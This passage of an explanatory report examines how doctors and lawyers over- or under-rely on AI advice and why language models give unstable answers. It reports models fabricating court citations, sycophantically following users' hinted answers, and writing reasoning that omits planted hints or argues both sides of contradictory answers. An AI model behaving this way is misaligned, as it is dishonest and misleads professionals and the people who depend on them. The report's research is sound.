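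A system can also mislead by failing to flag something. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined cancers that an AI had missed. Their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included more AI errors than a reader would normally see.

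Doctors also defer to wrong advice from people. In another experiment in the review, physicians received the same wrong advice, presented as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy to a similar extent. This suggests that part of the problem is how people respond to any advice when they are unsure. However, doctors can question a colleague, who will usually remember what they said the day before.

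Routine use may also weaken the knowledge doctors need to check AI output. Sánchez cites a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists, who look for adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in the mix of patients. In the AMA survey, 70% of physicians were concerned that medical students and residents would lose skills because of AI, but only 28% were worried about losing their own.

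### Good advice that doctors do not use

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model's correct answers. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 50 US physicians in late 2023. All of them could use their usual resources, such as medical reference sites and Google, and half could also use GPT-4. Each had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. The cases had never been published, so the model could not have learned the answers in training.

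The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, which excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. When the researchers gave the cases to GPT-4 without a physician, it scored 92%, much higher than the physicians who had access to it.

One explanation is underreliance. A physician who had settled on a diagnosis may have dismissed a correct suggestion that conflicted with it. But the physicians may never have received suggestions as good as those behind the 92%. The researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds and pasted in each whole case, while the physicians asked whatever they thought of. Goh and colleagues note that these models are sensitive to wording. The trial didn't measure how much each explanation contributed. GPT-4 is also old now, and a current model's performance might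 drop less when a busy doctor writes the prompt.

The best evidence against widespread copying comes from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Patients told a chatbot their symptoms before seeing a specialist, and it wrote the specialist a report with a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Consultations took 3.14 minutes when patients had used the chatbot alone and 4.41 minutes when they had not used it, a difference of 28.7%.

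Tao and colleagues then checked whether the doctors had adopted the chatbot's conclusions. They trained a classifier to distinguish the clinical notes of patients who had used the chatbot from those of patients who hadn't. It did little better than chance, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.57 (P = 0.81). They also found no significant difference when they compared histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests and treatment plans separately. They call this "compelling evidence" that the doctors were not directly adopting the model's text.

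Comparing the two sets of notes gives good evidence that the chatbot didn't change their overall pattern, but much weaker evidence about what happens when the chatbot is wrong. If its suggested diagnosis is usually the one the doctor would have reached anyway, doctors could routinely copy it without making the two sets look different. The few cases where a wrong suggestion changed a decision would be hard to find among hundreds of ordinary ones, and the researchers planted no errors that would have made them easier to spot. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found the tool useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 picked its preliminary diagnoses as among its most valuable features.

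The specialists also spent only about 15 seconds on each report. A doctor who skims the report and then examines the patient has other evidence, which may protect against a wrong suggestion. The physicians in Lahore had a written vignette and no patient to examine.

Overreliance and underreliance can both occur because doctors often can't tell good advice from bad. Sánchez suggests that this depends on how hard the advice is to check. When software marks a suspicious spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can look at it again in seconds. A fluent argument for a diagnosis is harder to check, because doing so takes much the same reasoning as working out the diagnosis from scratch. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis, but it would explain why AI has helped doctors in large trials of cancer screening and colonoscopy but not in the trial by Goh and colleagues. It also fits Steyvers and colleagues'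 finding that lay readers can tell right model answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

### Invented citations in court

There are few public records of clinicians placing too much trust in a model. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, had received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor. There is far more evidence about lawyers because courts publish their rulings.

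Language models sometimes invent legal cases, with names, dates and quotations. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury claim against an airline in New York. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the claimant's lawyers filed a submission that relied on at least six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the court and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

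Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a database that mainly covers rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a separate British count, reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

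Several rulings from 2026 show how professionals come to rely on model answers. In July, the Eleventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ordered a lawyer whose brief cited two nonexistent opinions to pay legal fees and referred him for possible discipline. Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026) reports that he told the judges only that the material had not come from "a verified review of the cited opinions". The judges suspected he had used AI but did not establish it. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge fined only two of them, because the third said he had received the filing at the last minute and still took responsibility for it.

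In Britain, a senior Crown prosecutor cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search. A professional can therefore rely on a language model without intending to use one.

Judges can also rely too heavily on model answers. On 22 October 2026 another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, cancelled an injunction that Judge Henry Wingate had issued against a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges, and gave the case to a different judge (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*). Besides the fabricated parties, Wingate's orders contained invented quotations and a nonexistent case. In a letter that Senator Chuck Grassley released in October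 2025, Wingate had explained that a law clerk used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft one of the orders. Unlike a lawyer's brief, a judge's order takes effect without an opponent first having the chance to challenge it.

These cases are strong evidence that some professionals don't check what a model gives them. A lawyer who files an invented case can't have read it, and so can't have tested the argument that rests on it. It's hard to estimate from these cases how common this is, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-assisted research. If most of the profession uses AI every week, 800 cases involving lawyers is a small number. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

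The number of new cases has also started to fall, with Charlotin logging 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter stood at 117 when Robert wrote, with more than a month to go. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. If he is right, it is weak evidence that lawyers have become more careful, because a lawyer who pastes in a model's research unread is less likely to be caught now that models invent fewer cases.

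### Errors that leave no trace

Anyone can look up a citation. Free Law Project, the non-profit for which Hicks writes, runs a free service that matches citations against more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it cannot find. The opposing lawyer, the judge or a researcher can run this check years later with nothing but the document. Other errors take more work to find. Hicks lists four kinds of mistake, to which the table adds the unstable conclusion:

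| Mistake | What can expose it |
|---|---|
| The cited case doesn't exist | A search of court records |
| The case exists but doesn't support the point | A careful reading of the case |
| A later court has overturned the case | A service that tracks the status of decisions |
| The argument is weak or concedes too much | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |
| The model would often have reached the opposite conclusion | More runs of the same question |

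The two non-compete memos from the law firm would pass every check except the last. Their citations are real, they describe the cases accurately, and each makes a sensible argument. Reading one memo can't reveal the instability, because the evidence is in the other answers the model could have given to the same prompt. To find it, someone would have to think of asking again, and would need the original prompt and access to the same version of the model. If a court later rejects the memo's argument, the firm will treat it as an ordinary loss. A database like Charlotin's therefore can't include such cases, however many there are.

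Errors in the middle of the table are already harder to see than invented cases. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer whose filing attributed invented quotations to real cases. When he learned of the problem, he removed the quotation marks but didn't correct the filing's false claims about the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained over 200 staff and adopted a policy on AI. The judge made him pay $2,500 himself. As in the Lahore trial, training was not enough to prevent the mistake.

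Consultants have had similar trouble. In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that Deloitte Australia would refund the Australian government part of the A$440,000 it had paid for a report on a welfare compliance system. The report cited academic papers that didn't exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. A University of Sydney researcher noticed the errors because he had never heard of a book that the report attributed to a law professor. Deloitte published a corrected version, which disclosed that the team had used a language model. The government department said the recommendations had not changed.

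That may be reasonable, because Deloitte's staff may have reached the recommendations without the model. But readers of the corrected report cannot tell whether they did. The false references were visible, and an outsider found them. If a model had also shaped a recommendation, and would have given a different one on another run, nobody could have discovered that from the text.

### Whether fluency is the cause

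NEJM Clinician introduces the Lahore trial by asking how vulnerable physicians are to a "fluency trap", but the trial can't isolate the effect of fluency. Both groups read advice from the same model, and the planned difference between them was whether the advice contained errors. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but notes that none of the studies in the review tested this directly.

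Several results suggest that fluency is not the main cause of overreliance, which can be severe even without good prose. In the mammography experiment, radiologists lost between 37 and 60 points after seeing a wrong category with no argument for it. The early-stage residents went wrong after reading a percentage and a brief interpretation. People are also more likely to accept an answer when the case is unclear, they face a deadline or they have no colleague to ask. The lawyers in *Mata* said they had turned to ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases.

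There are also signs that fluency adds to the problem. Seven of the German trainees said that plausible-sounding answers could lead doctors to adopt suggestions uncritically. One said that "the answers are already very elaborate, then you tend to rely on it". *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes research in which physicians deferred more to a model if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, especially if they read its explanation first. In the lay experiments, too, explanations tended to increase agreement. But doctors ought to respond to the reasons in an explanation, and none of these findings separates the effect of those reasons from the effect of good prose.

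A trial could separate the effect of fluency from the effect of giving reasons by preparing each piece of advice in three versions: the verdict alone, the verdict with reasons in rough notes, and the verdict with the same reasons in polished prose. The difference in how often doctors accepted the rough and polished versions would measure the effect of fluency. Other clinicians would have to confirm that these two versions contained the same facts and expressed the same degree of certainty, since polishing can easily remove expressions of doubt. Half the advice in each version would need to be wrong. If polish raised acceptance of right and wrong advice equally, it would increase reliance without making doctors better at choosing which advice to follow.

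The trial would also need a group that receives no advice, which the Lahore trial lacked. Researchers could instead ask every physician for a diagnosis before showing the advice, and see who changes their mind. But the Columbia findings suggest that asking first might make physicians less deferential, so a separate group is the safer baseline.

Such a trial would have to be larger than the existing ones. Suppose physicians accept wrong advice 50% of the time in rough notes and 60% in polished prose. The usual formula for the number of judgements needed in each version is

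$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two acceptance rates, and the constants give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 0.5 and 0.6, $n$ is about 385. The group with flawed advice in Lahore had at most 66 such judgements, from 22 physicians with three flawed cases each. At three per physician, the new trial would need about 130 physicians for each version, and somewhat more because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Showing every physician all three versions, on different cases, would bring the total down.

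Studies of reliance should measure more than whether professionals accept an answer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, an explanation more than halved the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer. If polished prose has the same effect on doctors, it could discourage them from asking the model again, even if it doesn't change their first decision.

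## Why the same question can get different answers

Two associates who ask a model about the same non-compete clause can get opposite memos even if their prompts are identical, because of chance in how the model picks words or tiny variations in its arithmetic. Rephrasing the question, reordering the options, adding a stray detail or hinting at the desired answer also changes the probability of each conclusion. Any of these can matter a great deal when opposing conclusions have similar probabilities, but hardly at all otherwise.

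### Random sampling

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates sampling with an invented customer-support agent choosing its next step in a refund dispute. At a temperature of 1, looking up the order has a probability of 63.7%, escalating the case 20.2%, asking for clarification 14.2% and denying the request 1.9%. The software lays these probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, generates a number in that range and picks the option where the number falls. If the number is 0.50, the agent looks up the order, and if it is 0.70, the agent escalates the case. The customer's message and the model's scores are the same in both runs, but the runs may end in different decisions.

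The number comes from a pseudo-random generator, a formula whose output looks random but repeats exactly if it starts from the same value, called a seed. Fixing the seed therefore removes this source of variation, as long as the model, its input and its arithmetic also stay the same. But the input may differ between runs. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed doesn't stop a web page or a database from changing. If a legal research tool retrieves cases before it answers, the model may receive different cases on Monday and Friday even if the lawyer types the same question.

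### Arithmetic that depends on other users

Outputs can vary even at a temperature of zero, where the model doesn't choose words at random. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces this to rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it first subtracts $10^{20}$ from $10^{20}$ and then adds 0.1, it gets the correct answer, 0.1.

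The order of the additions changes because a provider's server handles many users' requests together, in a batch. The software picks a fast method for each batch size, and the methods group their additions differently. A doctor's question can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Thinking Machines Lab found that the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish, a common explanation for the differences, plays no part in the usual computation. Exactly the same batch gives the same result. Moving to a server with different hardware or software can also change the rounding.

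Such small differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". That difference is trivial, but a near-tie between "reasonable" and "unreasonable" could change the conclusion of a legal memo.

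Most of the resulting changes don't affect the final answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at a temperature of zero under three server loads. The text changed on 790 problems for one model and 484 for the other, but the final answer changed on only 33 (2.5%) and 16 (1.2%). Both models solved about 94% of the problems, so few were borderline. Final answers would probably change more often on hard professional questions.

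### Wording and format

Sampling and rounding can change the answer even when the prompt stays the same. Rewording the prompt gives the model different tokens to compute from, which changes the probabilities even if the edit means nothing to a human reader. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which altering only separators, capital letters or spacing changed performance. It also cites a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B, now an old model.

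Newer models need less careful prompting, but *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, concludes that sensitivity to prompts has changed form but not disappeared. Later models may still react to phrasing or to the requested output format. In *University of Amsterdam at the CLEF 2025 Eloquent Track*, Sotic and Kamps (2025) asked GPT-4.1 to rank six societal values, including safety, equality and individual freedom, and rewrote the request in nine styles. The model ranked a different value first when the request used technical language, and again when only the formatting changed. Sotic and Kamps tested a single question and mention no repeat runs, so chance may explain some of the changes in ranking.

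Two experiments give more reassuring results. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether models misuse what they remember about a user. When 50 items were reworded, the failure rate went from 36% to 34% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro, while GPT-5.2 stayed at 52% on a related measure. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models what they would attend to first in situations such as rain falling on both an unframed watercolour and a healthy dog in a waterproof coat. Paraphrasing 262 of these prompts caused no statistically reliable change in how often the models put the dog, or its equivalent, first.

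Like average accuracy, however, these overall rates can hide flips in opposite directions. GPT-5.2 failed on 26 of 50 items with each wording, but not necessarily the same 26. The results are good evidence that rewording doesn't push these models in one overall direction. A doctor with one patient needs to know whether rewording would change the verdict on that patient, which requires counting changed verdicts case by case.

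### Order and labels of the options

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) gave models dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In one, the car can drive on and kill three elderly people crossing on a red signal, or swerve into a barrier and kill its three passengers. The model had to reply "Case 1" or "Case 2". They then made small changes to the prompt and checked, for each dilemma, whether the model still chose the same outcome for the same people. The table gives results over 50,000 dilemmas for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the four models they tested in this way.

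| Change to the prompt | Choices that changed |
|---|---|
| Double bars separate the instruction from the scenarios | 10.9% |
| "Respond with one word only" becomes "Can you respond with one word only?" | 11.3% |
| "Better for autonomous driving" becomes "better for you" | 13.9% |
| The two scenarios swap places | 19.3% |
| The labels become "(A)" and "(B)" | 19.8% |
| The labels swap, so that "Case 2" comes before "Case 1" | 36.7% |

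Some of these flips are due to chance, because Oh and Demberg sampled at a temperature of 0.6. They report no reruns of the unchanged prompt, so the effect of chance can only be estimated. The double bars, a trivial edit, changed 10.9% of choices. Chance therefore probably accounts for no more than about that much, and the order and labels of the options must explain most of the larger figures. Oh and Demberg suspect that swapping the labels had the largest effect because lists that start with their second label are rare in training data. The flips caused by the change to "better for you" are less clearly a flaw in the model, since the new wording arguably makes it a different question.

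Smaller models did worse. Swapping the two scenarios changed 78% of Mistral 7B's choices, whereas swapping only the labels changed 10%. Oh and Demberg interpret this as a preference for a particular label. A preference for the scenario in a particular position seems to fit the figures better, because a model that always picked the same label would also have changed its choice when only the labels were swapped. Under either explanation, the people in the scenarios had little effect on the model's choice.

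A preference of this kind can look like a considered judgement. An earlier study by Takemoto reported several models' moral preferences in these dilemmas, but Oh and Demberg found that its software didn't distribute the options evenly. Sparing pets rather than humans, for example, was "Case 1" about three times as often as "Case 2". A model that merely leaned towards "Case 1" would seem to care more about pets. A lawyer who always asks "should we settle or go to trial?", in that order, could mistake a lean towards the first option for advice to settle.

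Oh and Demberg combined the changes into 16 versions of each prompt. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to all 16 in only 12.6% of dilemmas. They then tried cases with an obvious answer, in which the car could either kill the pedestrians or swerve and spare them. The model chose correctly in all 16 versions in 64.5% of these cases. It could evidently do the task, and the same trivial edits affected its answers much less when one option was clearly better. All the models in this experiment are now old, and a current one would probably do better on both sets.

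### Irrelevant details

Even irrelevant details enter a model's calculation. Models use a step called attention to weigh the words they have received so far. In a toy example, Hydari and Iqbal calculate weights of 31%, 44% and 25% for the words "refund", "order" and "please", so a quarter of the weight goes to "please", which is there only for politeness. Because the weights must add up to 100%, every extra word takes some from the others. A real model repeats this step many times and can learn to give irrelevant words little influence, but its design does not force that influence to zero. If a doctor mentions that her patient came by taxi, the scores for "admit" and "discharge" will both move slightly.

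The extra details can also come from outside the prompt. Some assistants store facts about a user and add them to later conversations, so two associates who paste in the same text may unknowingly send the model different inputs. In *PersistBench*, the failures of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro were cases of "cross-domain leakage", in which a stored memory inappropriately affects the response to an unrelated request. The test is designed to provoke such failures, so its rates don't describe ordinary use, and a stray memory won't necessarily change the model's conclusion.

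### Hints about the preferred answer

Users often reveal the answer they expect. One associate may ask, "Is this clause enforceable?", and another, "This clause looks far too broad to enforce. Do you agree?" *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers planted hints towards a particular answer. The models usually chose that answer and justified it, but almost never mentioned the hint, even though they would often have answered differently without it.

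Training methods may contribute. Oh and Demberg note that when training encourages answers that match users' beliefs, models start giving people the answers they want to hear, which is known as sycophancy. A hint about the user's beliefs pushes the verdict in a predictable direction, unlike a stray detail. Lawyers on opposite sides of a dispute could each describe the same clause from their client's point of view, and each could get a memo in that client's favour.

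### Why close cases are most exposed

Suppose that a model answers "yes" to a question with probability $p$ and "no" otherwise, and that two people each ask it once. They disagree if the first gets "yes" and the second "no", which has probability $p(1-p)$, or if the first gets "no" and the second "yes", which has the same probability. The chance of disagreement is therefore

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p).$$

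The chance that two answers disagree is 42% when $p = 0.7$, as in the two associates' case, but only 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, when $p = 0.95$. It peaks at 50%, when the model is equally likely to give either answer.

The same quantity determines how much a change of wording matters. If the verdict is a single choice between two tokens at a temperature of 1, $p$ depends only on the gap $d$ between their scores:

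$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dd} = p(1-p).$$

A small change in the gap therefore moves $p$ most when $p$ is near one half. The last column of the table shows the effect of a rewording that lowers the score of "yes" by 0.5 relative to "no".

| Probability of "yes" | Chance that two runs disagree | Probability of "yes" after the rewording |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 49.5% | 43% |
| 70% | 42% | 59% |
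| 95% | 9.5% | 92% |
| 99% | 2% | 98% |

At a temperature of zero, the rewording would have no effect in the last three rows, because "yes" remains the most likely answer. In the first row, it would reverse the verdict every time. The table is a simplification, since a real memo involves hundreds of choices rather than one, but the dilemmas and clear cases in Oh and Demberg's experiment differed as one would expect from the table.

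An average over many questions can hide frequent disagreement on the close ones. If a firm asks a model 100 questions, 90 of them with $p = 0.99$ and 10 with $p = 0.6$, two runs will disagree on about 6.6 of them. The ten close questions account for 4.8 of those disagreements, and these are probably the ones the firm most wanted advice on.

### Why the prose does not reveal a close call

When a model writes an answer, it does not ordinarily check how its other possible answers would have come out. It generates the reasons in the same way as the verdict. Reasons written after the verdict tend to support it, and a verdict written after the reasons tends to follow from whichever points happened to come first. So if a model would reach one verdict 55% of the time and the opposite verdict 45% of the time, it can produce two memos that disagree but both sound settled.

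Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* that models can give coherent reasons for contradictory answers even when the prompt contains no planted hint. They wrote 4,834 pairs of factual questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", and removed pairs for which answering yes to both or no to both could be correct. Each model answered every question ten times and explained its reasoning.

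In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was first asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no, on the grounds that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered no again, this time because "south of" supposedly has no practical meaning for places on different continents. Across 200 runs of each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time. Someone who asked each question once would therefore get these contradictory answers about 62% of the time, each with a plausible argument.

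Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions only if accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors fitted a general bias towards yes or no on similar questions. The rates therefore largely exclude contradictions due to chance alone.

| Model | Pairs with systematic contradictions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
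| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

Models that reason at length before they answer did best. Current models mostly work this way and may do better still on questions of this kind. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking contradicted itself more often than its predecessor. When the researchers raised the model's thinking budget from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, it even contradicted itself slightly more often, because it began to invent reasons for answers it had previously declined to give. They also cite other work suggesting that irrelevant information distracts models more as their reasoning gets longer.

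These models may settle on an answer first and justify it afterwards, but this isn't certain. A different wording might instead lead a model to recall different facts, and in well over half of the contradictory pairs the model did change its facts, for example by giving a film two release dates. But in a median of 18% of pairs it used the same facts and argued differently, which a difference in recall can't explain. Measurements of the models' internal states also partly revealed, before the reasoning began, whether they leaned towards yes or no.

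A coherent argument gives a professional reader only weak evidence that the model would reach the same verdict again. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is better for spotting bad answers than for certifying good ones. Their questions had right answers, so when two explanations contradicted each other, at least one had to contain a mistake. They expect such problems to be harder to detect on matters of judgement, where several arguments can be valid.

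### What repeatable output would fix

Engineers now know how to remove the variation that comes from server load. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out identical. With the fix, a test job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that this slowdown is why operators have largely reserved repeatable output for debugging and verification.

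Newer methods make answers repeatable with less slowdown. Xin and colleagues keep the fast routines and fix the choice between them in advance. Their system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a standard one, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing repeatable modes. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads each batch to control its shape, and reports 15% to 324% more output in the same time than making every routine insensitive to batch size. Sampled answers can also be repeated if the random seeds are fixed. Xin and colleagues replayed 512 sampled answers from each of three models this way, at a temperature of 1, and every one matched exactly.

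*Vosti* (2026) explains that these guarantees must cover the whole serving system, including the software that schedules requests and reuses earlier work, because even with fixed arithmetic, the answer can differ if the input changes. The system by Xin and colleagues repeats its output only with the same model, setup and settings, so the answer may change if a provider updates any of them.

Within those limits, repeatable output eliminates repeat instability, because an identical prompt always gets the same answer. It doesn't make that answer more likely to be the model's usual one. If $p$ is 0.7 and the provider fixes the seed, everyone who sends that prompt gets the same verdict, but there is a 30% chance that the chosen seed produces the minority verdict.

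Even with a fixed seed or a temperature of zero, rewording a prompt can change the answer, because the new prompt is a different input with its own scores. With a fixed seed, the new wording can lead to different text, much as a fresh random draw would. At a temperature of zero, it can change which of two nearly tied options scores higher. Two associates who paste in the same question would always get the same memo, but a colleague who writes "twelve months" instead of "one year" could still get one with the opposite conclusion. Repeating the prompt would also no longer reveal that the answer was a close call. A partner who ran the original prompt 20 times would get 20 identical memos, even if the model's probabilities had been split 55 to 45 between opposite conclusions.

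## Instability measured in medical judgements

A model's medical judgements might change easily, because many bedside decisions have two defensible answers. Researchers have tested this by repeating a question word for word, rewriting a patient's message in another tone, adding trivial details to a record, changing who is asking, and translating the question. Some models almost never changed their judgement, while one gave something other than its usual judgement in about a third of runs. The choice of cases and the age of the models probably explain much of that range.

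### The same question, word for word

Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, put four short vignettes to six models, five times each. Every vignette ended in a question that doctors themselves answer differently:

- Should a man with heart failure get a transfusion when his haemoglobin has slipped to 6.9, just below the usual threshold of 7?
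- Should a woman restart her blood thinner before she goes home, soon after doctors sealed a bleeding ulcer?
- Should a man who is recovering from pneumonia go home although a kidney test has worsened slightly?
- Should a woman who must pause her blood thinner for a procedure take a short-acting one in the meantime, which doctors call bridging?

The researchers used the models' public websites in spring 2025, kept the default settings and wrote brief prompts, as a busy doctor would. The table gives each model's most common answer and how many of the five runs produced it.

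| | Transfuse? | Restart? | Discharge? | Bridge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No, 4 | Yes, 4 | Yes, 5 | No, 5 |
| o1 | Yes, 5 | No, 3 | No, 5 | No, 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No, 3 | No, 5 | No, 4 | No, 5 |
| Grok 3 | Yes, 3 | No, 3 | Yes, 4 | Yes, 3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes, 4 | Yes, 4 | No, 5 | No, 3 |
| OpenEvidence | Yes, 5 | Yes, 5 | Yes, 5 | No, 5 |

All five answers agreed in 12 of the 24 cells. Six cells split four to one and six split three to two. In a four-to-one split, 4 of the 10 possible pairs of answers conflict, and in a three-to-two split 6 of the 10 do. Averaged over the whole table, two doctors who each asked the same model the same question once would have received opposite recommendations

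$$\frac{6 \times 0.4 + 6 \times 0.6}{24} = 25\%$$

of the time. In a post for Penn LDI, a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the researchers wrote that disagreement between models hadn't entirely surprised them, since six doctors would probably disagree too. They were more surprised that models disagreed with themselves.

OpenEvidence, the only one of the six models built for medicine, never changed its recommendation. Twenty runs are too few to establish that it never would. If it had a 10% chance of departing from its usual answer on each run, it would still have given the same answer in all twenty about 12% of the time. Its answers were also the shortest and most definite, which Landon and colleagues think could hide how uncertain the decisions were. None of the six models' answers mentioned that the cases were inherently uncertain.

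In one of the unanimous cells, Gemini advised against discharge all five times and consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury.

Newer models look much steadier. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* tested 12 models on 50 ethical dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital involuntarily. Each model answered every case ten times at a temperature of 1. The median model gave the same recommendation in at least nine of the ten runs on 82% of the cases, even though many of these cases divided a panel of physicians. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and four other models gave the same answer in all ten runs on at least three quarters of the cases.

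These results are compatible with those of Landon and colleagues, because the studies used different kinds of cases as well as models of different ages. The dilemmas closed off obvious third options, made it hard to postpone the decision and stated what the patient or family wanted. The vignettes about transfusion and discharge left most of this open, so a model could fill the gaps differently on each run. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation. For both of its invented patients, recommendations varied more with a short description than with a long one in three prompt formats. A doctor who types two lines between appointments is therefore probably getting less stable advice than most published tests suggest.

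Consistency also varies with model size. *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2026) applied the same nine-out-of-ten standard to multiple-choice exam questions, some of them medical. Small models typically met it on 50% to 85% of questions. Three larger models, which answered only the general-knowledge questions, met it on 87% to 98% at a temperature of 1. Results for the largest commercial models may not apply to a small model that a hospital runs on its own computers.

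Even 82% leaves nine of the 50 dilemmas on which the median model departed from its usual recommendation at least twice in ten runs.

### The same complaint in a different tone

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, measured how much it affects models and physicians when patients describe the same symptom calmly, dramatically or hesitantly. They took 1,954 cases from medical exams, patients' Reddit posts and messages to cancer clinics. GPT-4o rewrote these in up to four ways, by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, or making the tone more "colourful" or more uncertain. They changed the tone only in text written in a patient's voice.

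The changes were small. In one colourful version, "My arms sometimes hurt when I sneeze" became "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze". The uncertain versions added words such as "maybe" and "I think".

Five models and ten physicians answered three yes-or-no questions about the cases: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether the patient should see a clinician in person, and whether to order a test, a referral or some other medical resource. For 671 of the cases, three physicians read the original text, and their majority answer became the answer key for every version of the case. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

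GPT-4o agreed with the answer key 91.7% of the time on the original texts, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). Its agreement fell by about 10 percentage points under the colourful tone. The first three columns below cover only the Reddit posts, where the same cases appear in all three tones. The last column covers all the sources and all four rewrites, but only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same.

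| | Original posts | Colourful | Uncertain | Change where the physician majority held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.1% | 83.1% | 85.2% | +0.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% | 79.8% | 81.6% | −3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.1% | 80.8% | 78.8% | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 85.8% | 71.4% | 72.5% | −13.0 |
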